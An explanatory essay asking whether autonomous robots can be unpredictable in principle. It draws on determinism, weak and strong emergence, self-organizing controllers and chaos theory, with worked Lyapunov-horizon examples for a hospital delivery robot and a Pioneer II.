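# Can autonomous robots be unpredictable in principle?

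## What it takes to predict a robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without step-by-step human commands. Examples include self-driving cars, robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse carriers and some weapons. People build these robots to cope with situations that nobody described to them beforehand, so even the builders cannot list everything a robot will do. The surprises may come only from missing data and limited computing power, or some may be impossible for any observer to foresee, which is roughly what "unpredictable in principle" means.

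The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), describes an autonomous robot as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. For example, a hospital delivery robot, a cabinet on wheels that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, comes to a junction. The left corridor is shorter but passes the lifts, where beds and visitors collect; the right corridor is longer and usually empty. A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby objects and people, perhaps ten times a second. The controller, the program that turns sensor readings and memory into actions, estimates how long each corridor would take and sends speeds to the wheel motors. The robot moves about ten centimetres, and the loop repeats with a scan from its new position.

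What the robot does depends on more than its controller. It needs more room to brake when its cabinet is full, and its wheels slip on a wet floor. Visitors who step aside or stop to stare change what its scanner picks up next. For this reason, the ICRC says that predictability depends not only on a robot's design but also on the environment, how the robot interacts with it and how complex the task is. A robot that behaves predictably in one building may therefore not do so in another.

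Engineers used to write most controllers as explicit rules. Many are now neural networks whose behaviour comes from training, and some robots get their plans or even their movements from language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Such a network is still a program, so anyone with a copy can run it, even if nobody can tell what it will do by reading its millions or billions of numbers.

### The five parts of a prediction

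We cannot say whether the robot's behaviour at the junction is predictable until we specify who or what is predicting, what information the predictor has, how much computing time it gets, how far ahead it looks, and what it is trying to predict.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI systems as a research field, formally defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor from a given family can reach with a given amount of data, memory and computing, when forecasting a given outcome at a given distance ahead. The paper gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. The first does badly on winding roads, so a simple formula with one variable forecasts its failures well. Another needs two variables, windingness and fog. For the last two, no simple formula in those variables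 works, and a passenger who knows the average can't tell which trips to avoid.

In the hospital, a visitor who has never seen the robot can only guess whether it will turn left or right. A porter who has followed it for a year knows that it avoids the lifts at mealtimes. The engineer who maintains it can run a copy of its controller. But skill does not make up for missing information. If the engineer has only last month's log while the porter can see a bed coming out of the lift, the porter will probably predict the robot's turn better.

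Now suppose the engineer has a copy of the controller, its memory and the live scanner readings. On a processor like the robot's own, the copy calculates the robot's turn correctly, but only as the robot makes it, which is too late for a forecast. A processor ten times as fast gives the answer before the robot turns. But to look several seconds ahead, the copy needs scanner readings that do not exist yet, so the engineer also has to simulate the corridor and the people in it.

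A robot's behavior is usually harder to predict further ahead. Its momentum makes its motion easy to forecast over the next half second, but its route over the next ten minutes depends on people who have not yet entered the corridor. In some systems, tiny initial differences also grow exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. But the number of deliveries next month may be easier to forecast than the minute the robot reaches the junction this afternoon, because small variations average out over the month.

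That last comparison also changed what is being predicted, which is where most confusion arises. The target may be the exact path in centimetres, the next action (left or right), the final result (the medicine arrives by noon) or only the probabilities. A robot that always finds some way round an obstacle has a predictable result but an unpredictable path. If a robot turns left on seven mornings out of ten, in no discernible order, an observer can predict the odds of a left turn tomorrow but cannot reliably predict the turn itself. When several robots share a building, the target may also be something they produce together, such as a traffic jam. This may be emergent behaviour, which is not specified by any rule in any single controller.

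*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel 2020), a report on military robots for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it does its task as well in use as it did in testing. Its operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate its individual actions. If the delivery robot completed 99 of 100 deliveries in trials and keeps up that rate on the wards, it is technically predictable, even if no nurse can say which corridor it will take. A robot that has to handle situations its operators cannot foresee will be somewhat unpredictable operationally, because it will take actions they cannot foresee in detail.

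The ICRC distinguishes instead between knowing the process by which a system works (predictability in a narrow sense) and knowing the outcome of using it (predictability in a broad sense). Its example is the anti-personnel landmine, a very crude autonomous weapon. The process is well understood, since the mine goes off whenever something above a certain weight presses on it, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. The consequences of using a machine can therefore be highly unpredictable even if it has almost no controller. Limiting the task, area and time of operation makes those consequences easier to foresee without changing the controller.

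The ICRC concludes that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree, because their environment triggers them. This is a sound point about what operators can know when they switch a machine on, but it does not show that prediction is impossible. For example, someone who knew where and when people would walk could predict when a landmine would explode.

### Determinism and Laplace's demon

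A system is deterministic if the same complete state and the same inputs always give the same next state. The landmine and an ordinary computer program both come close to this. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls the world deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Both definitions concern only the system itself, whereas predictability also depends on who or what is making the prediction.

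The two ideas have been hard to separate ever since the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Laplace described an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every being at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the past or the future. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. In terms of the five parts of a prediction, the demon is a predictor with complete information and unlimited computing power that can predict every detail of the world any distance ahead.

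Laplace did not think that people could do the same. He wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, and he went on to argue for probability theory. In his view, a molecule of air follows its path as strictly as a planet follows its orbit, and the only difference is our ignorance. Probability depends partly on that ignorance and partly on our knowledge. A blog post, *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), takes this to be Laplace's real point and divides what the demon needs into laws, data and computing. Perfect prediction fails when any of the three is lacking.

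The philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability as late as 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this definition and holds that, for humans and other finite agents, the two are not logically connected. The delivery robot's controller may be strictly deterministic even though no one in the hospital can forecast the robot's path. A truly random jitter of a few millimetres in its steering would make the robot indeterministic, but it would still predictably reach the ward every time.

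A robot with a deterministic controller is also not a closed system, because inputs keep arriving from outside. The encyclopedia's extreme example is a woman who stays outdoors because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not determine her decision, because the starlight had not yet entered it. If no influence travels faster than light, determining events a month ahead requires the state of everything within one light-month. By the same reasoning, strictly determining what the delivery robot will do over the next ten minutes requires the state of everything within ten light-minutes, including the Sun. Hardly any of that affects a robot in a hospital corridor, but a forecast that leaves it out is an approximation.

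*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* shows that unpredictability falls to zero if the outcome follows deterministically from the recorded history and the family of predictors contains every computable function. This result guarantees that a correct predictor exists in an infinite collection, but it does not provide a way to find that predictor or run it in time. The paper calls the search for a perfect predictor intractable in practice.

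The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that determinism can also be an empty claim. If the present state of the world, as physicists describe it, does not fix the future, a determinist can add hidden variables to the description until it does. Experiments can test the claim that the present determines everything only if it comes with further requirements, such as a ban on influences that act instantly at a distance. Without them, the claim is of very little help in predicting a robot.

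### Practical, chance and Knightian unpredictability

If determinism does not settle the matter, what would? A more useful test is to improve the predictor and see which surprises remain.

Some unpredictability is practical, meaning that a physically possible predictor could forecast the behaviour and we merely lack the data, time or computing power. For example, a robot may surprise a nurse by turning right because of a bed that only its scanner could detect. Laplace gives the example of a comet that terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Its motion had been just as regular in 1456, when people could not yet predict it.

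Better data and faster computers cannot remove unpredictability that comes from chance, but a good predictor can still forecast the probability of each outcome. Suppose that the robot breaks ties between corridors using a device that measures a quantum process and favours left 70% of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* works through the equivalent case of a biased coin. A forecaster who knows the true probability and always says 70% still has an average squared error of 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, which no amount of computing can reduce to zero.

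In the third case, called Knightian unpredictability after the economist Frank Knight, no physically possible predictor could obtain reliable probabilities. This is a much stronger condition than having no reliable probabilities today. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, by Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, shows how easily a forecaster can end up without them. A forecaster with a perfect model of a system can manage uncertainty about its starting state by replacing a single prediction with a spread of probabilities. If the equations are slightly wrong, this method fails for the nonlinear models they study, in which effects are not proportional to causes. The engineer's simulation of the hospital is certainly wrong in places, so its odds may mislead. But a better model might correct them, and as long as such a model is physically possible, the unpredictability is practical.

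"Unpredictable in principle" covers chance and Knightian unpredictability, but not practical unpredictability, however severe. The first two make up genuine unpredictability, which more data or computing power would not remove. Some authors use a stricter standard. Aaronson regards a radioactive atom as merely probabilistic and reserves the deeper sort of unpredictability for systems without reliable odds. Much of this disagreement is about what is being predicted. Chance is enough to prevent a forecast of which way the robot will turn this time, but if the goal is only to give probabilities, there is a limit in principle only when the unpredictability is Knightian.

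### Is predictability only in the eye of the beholder?

If the same robot is predictable to the engineer and unpredictable to the visitor, one could object that "unpredictable" seems to describe the observer's ignorance, not the robot. Asking whether a robot is unpredictable in itself would then be like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where. Policy research lends this objection some support. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) write in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability is not static or universally measurable, and that it varies with the capacities of the people involved and with the surroundings.

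The objection is right about everyday uses of the word. Aaronson replies by considering the best observer that physics allows, rather than particular observers. He counts a system as predictable if some physically possible technology could yield trustworthy probabilities for its behaviour without destroying it. It does not matter whether anyone has built that technology or will do so in the next thousand years. He compares this with the question whether information can get from one place to another, where physicists want to know whether the laws of nature permit the signal, not whether a telephone line happens to connect the two places. On this definition, whether a system is predictable does not depend on who is observing it.

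Liability law uses a similar but more modest test. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the issue after an accident is whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. The designers' failure to predict it does not decide the case.

Without the physical limit in Aaronson's reply, one could always appeal to a demon or a god that knows the future, and every system would be predictable. The limit makes the question one for evidence, although some of its terms still need to be defined. Aaronson concedes that it is not obvious what a predictor may do to a system before it counts as having destroyed or replaced it. This is a serious difficulty for brains, because it is unclear whether swapping each neuron for an equivalent microchip would leave the same brain to predict. It is less of a problem for a robot with a digital controller, because an engineer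 can copy its program and memory exactly and leave the original running. Any unpredictability in such a robot must therefore come from the computation needed to run the copy, the physical parts that cannot be copied as exactly, or the corridor and the people in it.

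## Emergent behaviour

A digital controller only follows its program, so one might think it could never surprise its programmers. The mathematician Ada Lovelace made a related claim in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

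Alan Turing (1950) discussed the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had not calculated what to expect, or had calculated it carelessly. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and then be astonished by the result. He thought people who raise this objection assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

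Turing's surprise does not refute Lovelace, because the machine did what its circuits and program made it do. He was surprised because he had not worked out what that was. Someone who orders a machine to apply a rule a million times has in one sense ordered the result, but may have no idea what it will be. Turing also considered the objection that such a surprise comes from the observer's mind and is no credit to the machine. He answered that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us.

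Turing gave another example, a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned a different one within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. But anyone with a copy of the program could run it and get that result in two seconds. In both examples, people are surprised because they have done too little calculation or have too little information, so the behaviour is unpredictable only in practice.

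### A test based on surprise

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère tried to turn surprise into a usable test for emergence. They thought researchers who build lifelike systems called too many things emergent. When a bank's accounting program behaves oddly, the programmer debugs it, but when a group of simulated creatures behaves oddly, researchers may report "emergent behaviour" without looking for the cause.

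The test has three conditions:

- **Design:** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language called L1.
- **Observation:** An observer who knows the design fully describes what the running system does as a whole, in a different language called L2.
- **Surprise:** The causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to the observer.

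People are easy to surprise, so the third condition depends on how hard it is to overcome the surprise by working out the link.

For example, Langton's ant is a simulated ant that walks on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. L1 contains only colours, single steps and quarter turns, whereas L2 contains highways. Even an observer who knows the rules is surprised, so the ant passes the test.

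One wall-following robot has a behaviour that avoids obstacles and another that seeks walls, and together they make it travel alongside a wall. The roboticist Luc Steels called this emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses its constant distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagree, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily deduce the wall-following. *Emergent Behaviours In Autonomous Robots* (Hutt, Warwick and Goodhew, 2007) uses a looser criterion, under which behaviour is emergent if it is not explicitly specified in the system that generates it. This criterion alone covers much of what robots do, so it is more informative to also require that the behaviour is not obvious from the rules.

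But the result of the test depends on the observer as well as the system, because what is obvious changes with experience. Simulated birds flock if each one avoids crowding its neighbours, steers in their average direction and moves towards their average position. This was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987. By the time of the test, the technique was so common in computer graphics that Ronald and colleagues thought it might no longer pass, although the three rules were the same. A pass therefore does not show that the behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

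### The mail cart and the garbage collector

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply the test to two imaginary robots. The first is a cart that delivers mail in an office building by following lines painted on the floor. The client wants it to visit certain areas, not get stuck and leave people room to pass. These wishes are in L2, and the engineer meets them with a track layout, which is in L1. From geometry and experience with such carts, the engineer knows how the cart will behave on a given layout. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprise".

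The same client then orders a robot that roams the offices at night and picks up scraps of paper and empty cans. The engineer uses an evolutionary algorithm, which tries out many controllers, keeps the better ones and varies them to produce the next generation. The engineer specifies the goal in L2, as garbage collected, while the controllers work in L1, with sensor readings and motor commands. In tests, the final robot picks up 72% of the items it finds. The client is delighted, but the engineer cannot fully explain why the robot succeeds or why it takes such strange paths. If the client wants it to work in a different building, the engineer can only evolve it again.

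Ronald and Sipper call the engineer's reaction "unsurprising surprise" because it stays within well-defined bounds. The engineer expected the method to produce something that works and is hard to explain. They compare this reaction to planning your own surprise birthday party, and distinguish it from "surprising surprise", in which the observer is completely taken aback.

The 72% figure is invented, but the example shows that an engineer can predict a robot's behaviour without being able to explain it. If the tests covered 1,000 items and the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The engineer could then forecast fairly precisely how much garbage the robot will collect in similar offices. To predict which cans it will miss tonight, the engineer would have to run a copy of the controller in a simulation of the offices.

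The forecast may fail in offices unlike those in the tests. Ronald and Sipper mention neural networks for handwriting recognition that developed unexpected weaknesses after they went on sale. Classical engineers can rely on theories with known limits, but nobody has such a theory for an evolved controller. Ronald and Sipper therefore recommend extremely rigorous testing for any product that uses emergent methods. Such testing would be of little use if emergent behaviour had no stable regularities.

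### Weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) defines emergence without referring to surprise. He considers a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts' states change. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent exactly when it can be derived from this rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters or leaves the system and, if the rule involves chance, the result of each chance event. Simulating the system means applying the rule repeatedly, so looking twice as far ahead takes roughly twice as much work.

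Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and produces new patterns. It is not obvious from the rules whether it will grow forever, and as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run the game. The pattern stops growing after 1,103 steps.

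In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau compares this with a simpler rule, under which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then becomes a square that expands by one cell in every direction at each step. After *t* steps, the square is 2*t* + 1 cells wide, so we can calculate that it will be 2,207 cells wide after 1,103 steps without simulating those steps. The square's growth is therefore not weakly emergent.

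Some robots are too simple for weak emergence. Bedau (2008) says in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* that his concept does not apply to typical Braitenberg vehicles, whose sensors directly drive their motors. A robot that turns towards a lamp because the light speeds up one of its wheels may look purposeful, but its behaviour has a short explanation.

Weakly emergent behaviour can still be easy to predict in outline. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which both birth and survival require exactly two living neighbours. Almost every starting pattern turns into a chaotic mixture of living and dead cells that spreads across the grid. People who have watched a few runs can confidently predict that the next one will spread, but they have to simulate it to know which cells will be alive. Similarly, the garbage collector's engineer has a reliable percentage but no simple way to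 derive the robot's path.

### Why weak emergence is only a practical obstacle

By definition, weakly emergent behaviour follows from the system's rules and external conditions. Someone who has both can therefore simulate the system to predict the behaviour correctly. As with the copy of the delivery robot's controller, the simulation will produce the prediction before the robot acts if it runs on a faster computer than the robot's.

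Bedau links weak emergence to computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for systems whose behaviour no essentially simpler computation can determine. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but a faster machine can complete them sooner. Some simulations, such as Bedau's example of detailed models of the world's weather, are too large for any existing computer. That limit is severe, but it is a practical one if a larger computer would remove it.

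The forecast can also fail because the predictor does not know all the external conditions, such as who is about to enter the corridor or how a chance event will turn out. But these gaps would also prevent an exact forecast for the mail cart, whose behaviour is not emergent. Any genuine unpredictability therefore comes from the external conditions, and weak emergence only means that the predictor has to run a simulation.

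### Is emergence only ignorance?

One could object that "emergent" is just a name for what we have not yet explained. If a mathematician found a short formula for the R pentomino tomorrow, its growth would no longer seem emergent. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) includes an older note in which he calls emergence a psychological property, one that depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and how hard the observer finds the deduction. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Wilson (2013) raised a similar objection to Bedau, holding that weak emergence can only be a matter of what we know.

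Bedau replies that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If a genius like Newton discovers a shortcut for deriving some behaviour, we learn that the behaviour was never weakly emergent. The definition also does not depend on how slowly humans calculate. Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that calculates flawlessly and many orders of magnitude faster than people. It would still have to go through the simulation step by step to derive weakly emergent behaviour.

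This is a good reply to the claim that emergence exists only in the observer's mind, since the length of the shortest derivation does not depend on the observer. But it is hard to show that no shortcut exists. Bedau says only that "as far as anyone knows" the R pentomino has to be run, and the absence of a shortcut will usually be even less certain for a real robot. He also accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees, because some behaviour has a shortcut that exists in principle but is useless in practice.

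The supercalculator has to simulate, but it gets the right answer, and so quickly that the result might look instantaneous to us. The behaviour is therefore predictable in principle, even if Bedau is right that weak emergence is an objective feature of a system.

### Strong emergence

A stronger kind of emergence might be an obstacle to prediction in principle. Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent with respect to a low-level domain if truths about the phenomenon do not follow, even in principle, from truths in that domain. The patterns in the Game of Life are not strongly emergent, because they follow from the rules and the starting cells. Chalmers uses "weakly emergent" more loosely than Bedau, for phenomena that are merely unexpected given the low-level principles.

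Chalmers argues that if anything is strongly emergent with respect to physics, there must be fundamental laws beyond the physical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, defenders of strong emergence usually hold that wholes have new causal powers that their parts lack. This view conflicts with the causal closure of physics, the principle that every fundamental physical effect has a purely physical cause. Weak emergence is compatible with causal closure.

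Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. One of his reasons is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. But he finds it plausible that a person's brain state determines their conscious state by a law of nature. Someone who knew that law could predict the conscious state from the brain state. Strong emergence therefore does not by itself rule out prediction, although it does rule out deduction from physics alone.

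A new quality such as consciousness might also have no effect on a robot's movement. Strong emergence would make a robot's actions impossible to derive from its parts only if the state of the whole robot changed what the parts do in ways that the ordinary laws for those parts do not cover. Philosophers call this downward causation. Chalmers thinks the idea is coherent but does not know whether it ever happens, and he thinks it is most likely to be found in certain interpretations of quantum mechanics. Bedau is more critical of strong emergence, calling it "uncomfortably like magic" and complaining that its defenders keep citing the same decades-old papers.

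One could test for strong emergence in a robot with a digital controller by copying its program and memory exactly and giving the copy the same sensor readings. The robot's commands would have to differ repeatedly from the copy's after engineers had ruled out faulty hardware and random events in the components. Even this would not establish unpredictability in principle, because if the differences followed a new law, people could learn it and use it in forecasts. Nobody has shown a robot whose commands differ from its copy's under these conditions.

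Researchers who study language models use "emergent" in another sense, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, especially if it appears suddenly as models grow. They compare different models, whereas Bedau and Chalmers compare one system with its own parts. An emergent ability may surprise someone who extrapolated from smaller models, but the larger model's behaviour could still follow from its program and inputs.

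### Robots that build heaps

Real robots can also produce a result that none of their rules specifies. In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (1994), Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg had a group of mobile robots gather 81 randomly scattered objects into a single pile. The robots coordinated through stigmergy, in which a change that one individual makes to its surroundings triggers further building behaviour in the same individual or in others. Biologists first used this principle to explain how termites build. Holland and Melhuish describe it in *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics* as a major factor in many structures that social insects build.

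An even simpler, made-up rule shows how this can work. Each robot wanders at random until it touches an object. If it is carrying nothing, it picks the object up. Otherwise, it puts its load down next to the object.

The 81 scattered objects start as 81 heaps of one. The robots only put objects down next to other objects, so they never start a new heap, provided that they do not split one by taking objects from its middle. When a robot takes the last object from a heap, that heap is gone. The number of heaps can therefore go down but not up, and if the robots wander for long enough, only one will be left.

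A short argument is thus enough to predict the single heap, so the heap is not weakly emergent under this rule, even if it surprises someone who has just read the rule. But the argument is not enough to predict the heap's location, which depends on every turn and collision. The obvious way to find the location is to simulate them all. With real robots, the simulation would also need to include small differences in the wheels and floors.

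### Spontaneous behaviour without randomness

In the heap example, the robots' rules stay the same. A robot whose controller keeps changing can look much more spontaneous. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) produced such behaviour in simulated robots without giving them a goal or using random numbers to choose their actions.

Their controllers continually adjust to increase predictive information, also called excess entropy, which measures how much information a robot's past sensor readings give about its future ones. It is high when the readings vary a lot but can still be predicted from earlier ones. A robot scores low if it lies still, because its readings don't vary, or if it moves at random, because its past readings give little information about its future ones.

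The simplest case is a single artificial neuron whose output *s* feeds back into it through a sensor. Without noise, the neuron and its adjustable bias *h* follow two equations:

*s*ₜ = tanh(*C* *s*ₜ₋₁ + *h*ₜ₋₁)

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ − γ *s*ₜ

Here *C* is the strength of the feedback and γ is a positive number that sets how fast the bias changes. If *C* is slightly above 1 and *h* is near zero, the output can settle at either a positive or a negative value. If it settles at the positive value, the second equation lowers *h* at every step until that value is no longer stable and the output jumps to the negative one. Then *h* rises until the output jumps back. The neuron keeps switching between the two values without any randomness.

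Martius and colleagues used one neuron of this kind to control each of the 18 joints of the Armband, a simulated ring-shaped robot. Each neuron receives only the position of its own joint, so the joints influence one another only through the robot's body and surroundings. With the feedback strength fixed and the bias at zero, the robot hardly travelled. Once the biases could change fast enough, the joints began to move in coordination and the robot rolled. It climbed over an obstacle and reversed direction when it hit a wall, although nobody had programmed it to do either. When the researchers stopped the adjustments, it stopped moving.

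They also simulated a humanoid robot with 17 joints and a single controller for its whole body. It spent 40 minutes in each of four situations: on flat ground, hanging from a bungee-like spring, attached to a high bar and stuck in a narrow pit. It moved in a few coordinated patterns at a time, dropped them for others and sometimes returned to earlier ones. The controller's settings tended to be similar in runs from the same situation and different across situations, so the surroundings shaped the behaviour even though the robot had no task.

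The simulation was deterministic, so runs from the same starting state would have been identical. To get different runs, the researchers started the robot upright, tilted forward by half a degree, or tilted by five degrees. They conclude that a purely deterministic process can produce varied behaviour whose exact source looks "indecipherable" to an observer, and suggest that some of the variability of animals may arise in a similar way. They also argue that a robot is less autonomous if it relies on a random number generator, because its variations then do not come from its own dynamics.

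Spontaneous-looking behaviour is therefore poor evidence of randomness. An observer who saw only the humanoid's movements might give up on predicting them, but anyone with the program and the exact starting state could reproduce all 40 minutes. A physical robot's exact starting state is much harder to obtain, because every measurement of a joint angle has some error. The method also makes robots more sensitive to such errors, since it increases predictive information partly by amplifying small fluctuations in the loop between sensors and motors.

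## Chaos and the prediction horizon

Nobody can restart a physical robot from exactly the same state. The hospital's delivery robot leaves the pharmacy each morning from a few millimetres away from where it started the day before, with a slightly different battery charge and a different load. If such differences shrink or stay small, forecasters can ignore them. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially, so two almost identical starts soon lead to very different behaviour, even though every step is deterministic.

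### An argument that robots cannot be predicted

In October 1992, AAAI, an American society for research on artificial intelligence, held a symposium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on mobile robots in the real world. The roboticist Erann Gat contributed an essay arguing that chaos rules out any theory that strongly predicts what such robots do. AAAI's list of contents gives its title as *On the Role of Theory in the Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, while Gat (1995), in *Towards principled experimental study of autonomous mobile robots*, cites it with "Study" in place of "Control". The argument has four steps:

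1. The behaviour of real robots tends to be chaotic in the mathematical sense, so very small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.
2. Unengineered environments, which nobody has arranged to suit the robot, contain variations that cannot be modelled.
3. The effects of these variations will therefore always make the robot's behaviour unpredictable.
4. So no formal theory of robots in such environments can have strong predictive power.

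Gat presented the essay as unscientific and meant it to start a debate. He hoped someone would refute it with a theory whose falsifiable predictions held up in controlled experiments.

The third step is stronger than the first two allow. If robots only tend to be chaotic, some are not, and small variations may hardly affect those. The second step is also ambiguous, because a better-equipped predictor could model a bump in the floor that engineers may be unable to model today. Finally, a theory might predict whether a robot arrives without predicting its path. To see how much the argument rules out, we need to know how fast a robot's errors grow.

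### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose that two copies of a robot start a tiny distance *d*₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, their separation after a time *t* is on average about

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(λ*t*)

λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the two copies move apart. If time is in seconds, λ is a rate per second. Strictly, it is a limit for copies that start infinitely close together and run for an infinitely long time. The formula stops working once the separation is large, because the size of a room limits how far apart two robots in it can get.

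*Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (2024) explains that a system has as many Lyapunov exponents as its state has dimensions, because errors can grow in one direction while they shrink in another. The largest exponent matters most for prediction. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a system chaotic if its largest exponent is positive but the sum of all its exponents is negative. Nearby paths then separate exponentially but stay within a limited region. Young and Pugeault call the system unstable if the sum is also positive.

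The formula also tells us how far ahead we can forecast. Let *D* be the largest error we are willing to accept. The forecast is good enough until the time *T* at which the error reaches *D*:

*d*₀ e^(λ*T*) = *D*

Dividing by *d*₀ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(*D*/*d*₀)

Halving λ doubles the horizon, while halving the initial error adds only a fixed ln 2/λ, or about 0.7/λ. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the Lyapunov time 1/λ, as the point beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. This is a rule of thumb. An error grows by a factor of only about 2.7 in that time, so a forecast that starts out very accurate can stay useful for several Lyapunov times.

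### Measuring a real robot

In *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, Nehmzow and Walker (2003) estimated λ for a Pioneer II, a small wheeled research robot. They wanted a theory that would let engineers design control programs without trial and error, and thought it had to start from numbers that describe behaviour. In their view, behaviour arises from the robot, its task and its environment together, so they changed one of these at a time to see how λ changed.

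The robot drove around a square arena with smooth, light-coloured walls while an overhead camera recorded its position every 250 milliseconds. In the first experiment, it followed the walls for 54 minutes (13,041 data points), then wandered like a billiard ball, avoiding obstacles, for 109 minutes (26,196 points). The exponent was about 0.1 per second for wall following and about 0.3 per second for the billiard-ball task.

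In the second experiment, the robot repeated the billiard-ball task for 125 minutes with an obstacle in the centre of the arena and for 136 minutes with an obstacle off to one side. The exponent was again about 0.3 both times. Nehmzow and Walker concluded that the task affects the robot's behaviour far more than the environment does. They found this encouraging because engineers choose the control program but often cannot choose the environment.

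If we know the robot's position to within 1 cm and accept an error of up to 50 cm, then *D*/*d*₀ in the horizon formula is 50 and its logarithm is 3.91. Dividing this by the exponents gives a horizon of about 39 seconds (3.91/0.1) for wall following and about 13 seconds (3.91/0.3) for the billiard-ball task. A measurement 1,000 times more precise adds ln 1,000 = 6.91 to the logarithm, which extends the horizon by 69 seconds for wall following and 23 seconds for the billiard-ball task. The last row of the table assumes we know the robot's position to within the width of an atom.

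| Initial error | Horizon at λ = 0.1 per second | Horizon at λ = 0.3 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 39 s | 13 s |
| 0.01 mm | 108 s | 36 s |
| 0.0000001 mm (about one atom) | 223 s | 74 s |

These figures assume that the model of the robot and the arena is perfect and that only the starting position is slightly wrong. They also assume that errors grow at the same rate at every scale, which nobody has checked for this robot.

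The experiment only partly supports Gat's first step. The exponents are positive, but their size depends on the program, so an engineer who wants a more predictable robot can choose a different program. The three arenas also don't show that the environment hardly matters in general, because they were the same enclosure with at most one obstacle added, and nobody walked through them. Nehmzow and Walker said that their results needed further consolidation. They also predicted that the same two exponents would appear in a differently shaped arena, which is the kind of testable claim Gat had asked for.

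### A chaotic robot with almost no controller

Rañó (2014), in *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, proved that even a robot with hardly any program can be chaotic. He studied a type 2b Braitenberg vehicle, in which each of two sensors directly drives the wheel on the opposite side, and a stronger signal makes that wheel turn faster. The vehicle therefore turns towards whatever it senses and speeds up as it approaches.

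Let *F* be the speed that the stimulus produces at each point on the floor. The vehicle's speed is *F*, and its turning rate depends on how steeply *F* rises from its right side to its left. Rañó showed that, if the distance between the sensors equals the distance between the wheels, these are the equations for a frictionless ball of unit mass rolling in a landscape of height

*V* = −½ *F*²

A stronger stimulus makes a deeper valley. As the vehicle moves, its kinetic energy ½*F*² and potential energy −½*F*² always have the same sum, as the ball's do. What physicists know about balls in valleys therefore also applies to the vehicle. The ball moves regularly in a simple round valley but chaotically in valleys of many other shapes.

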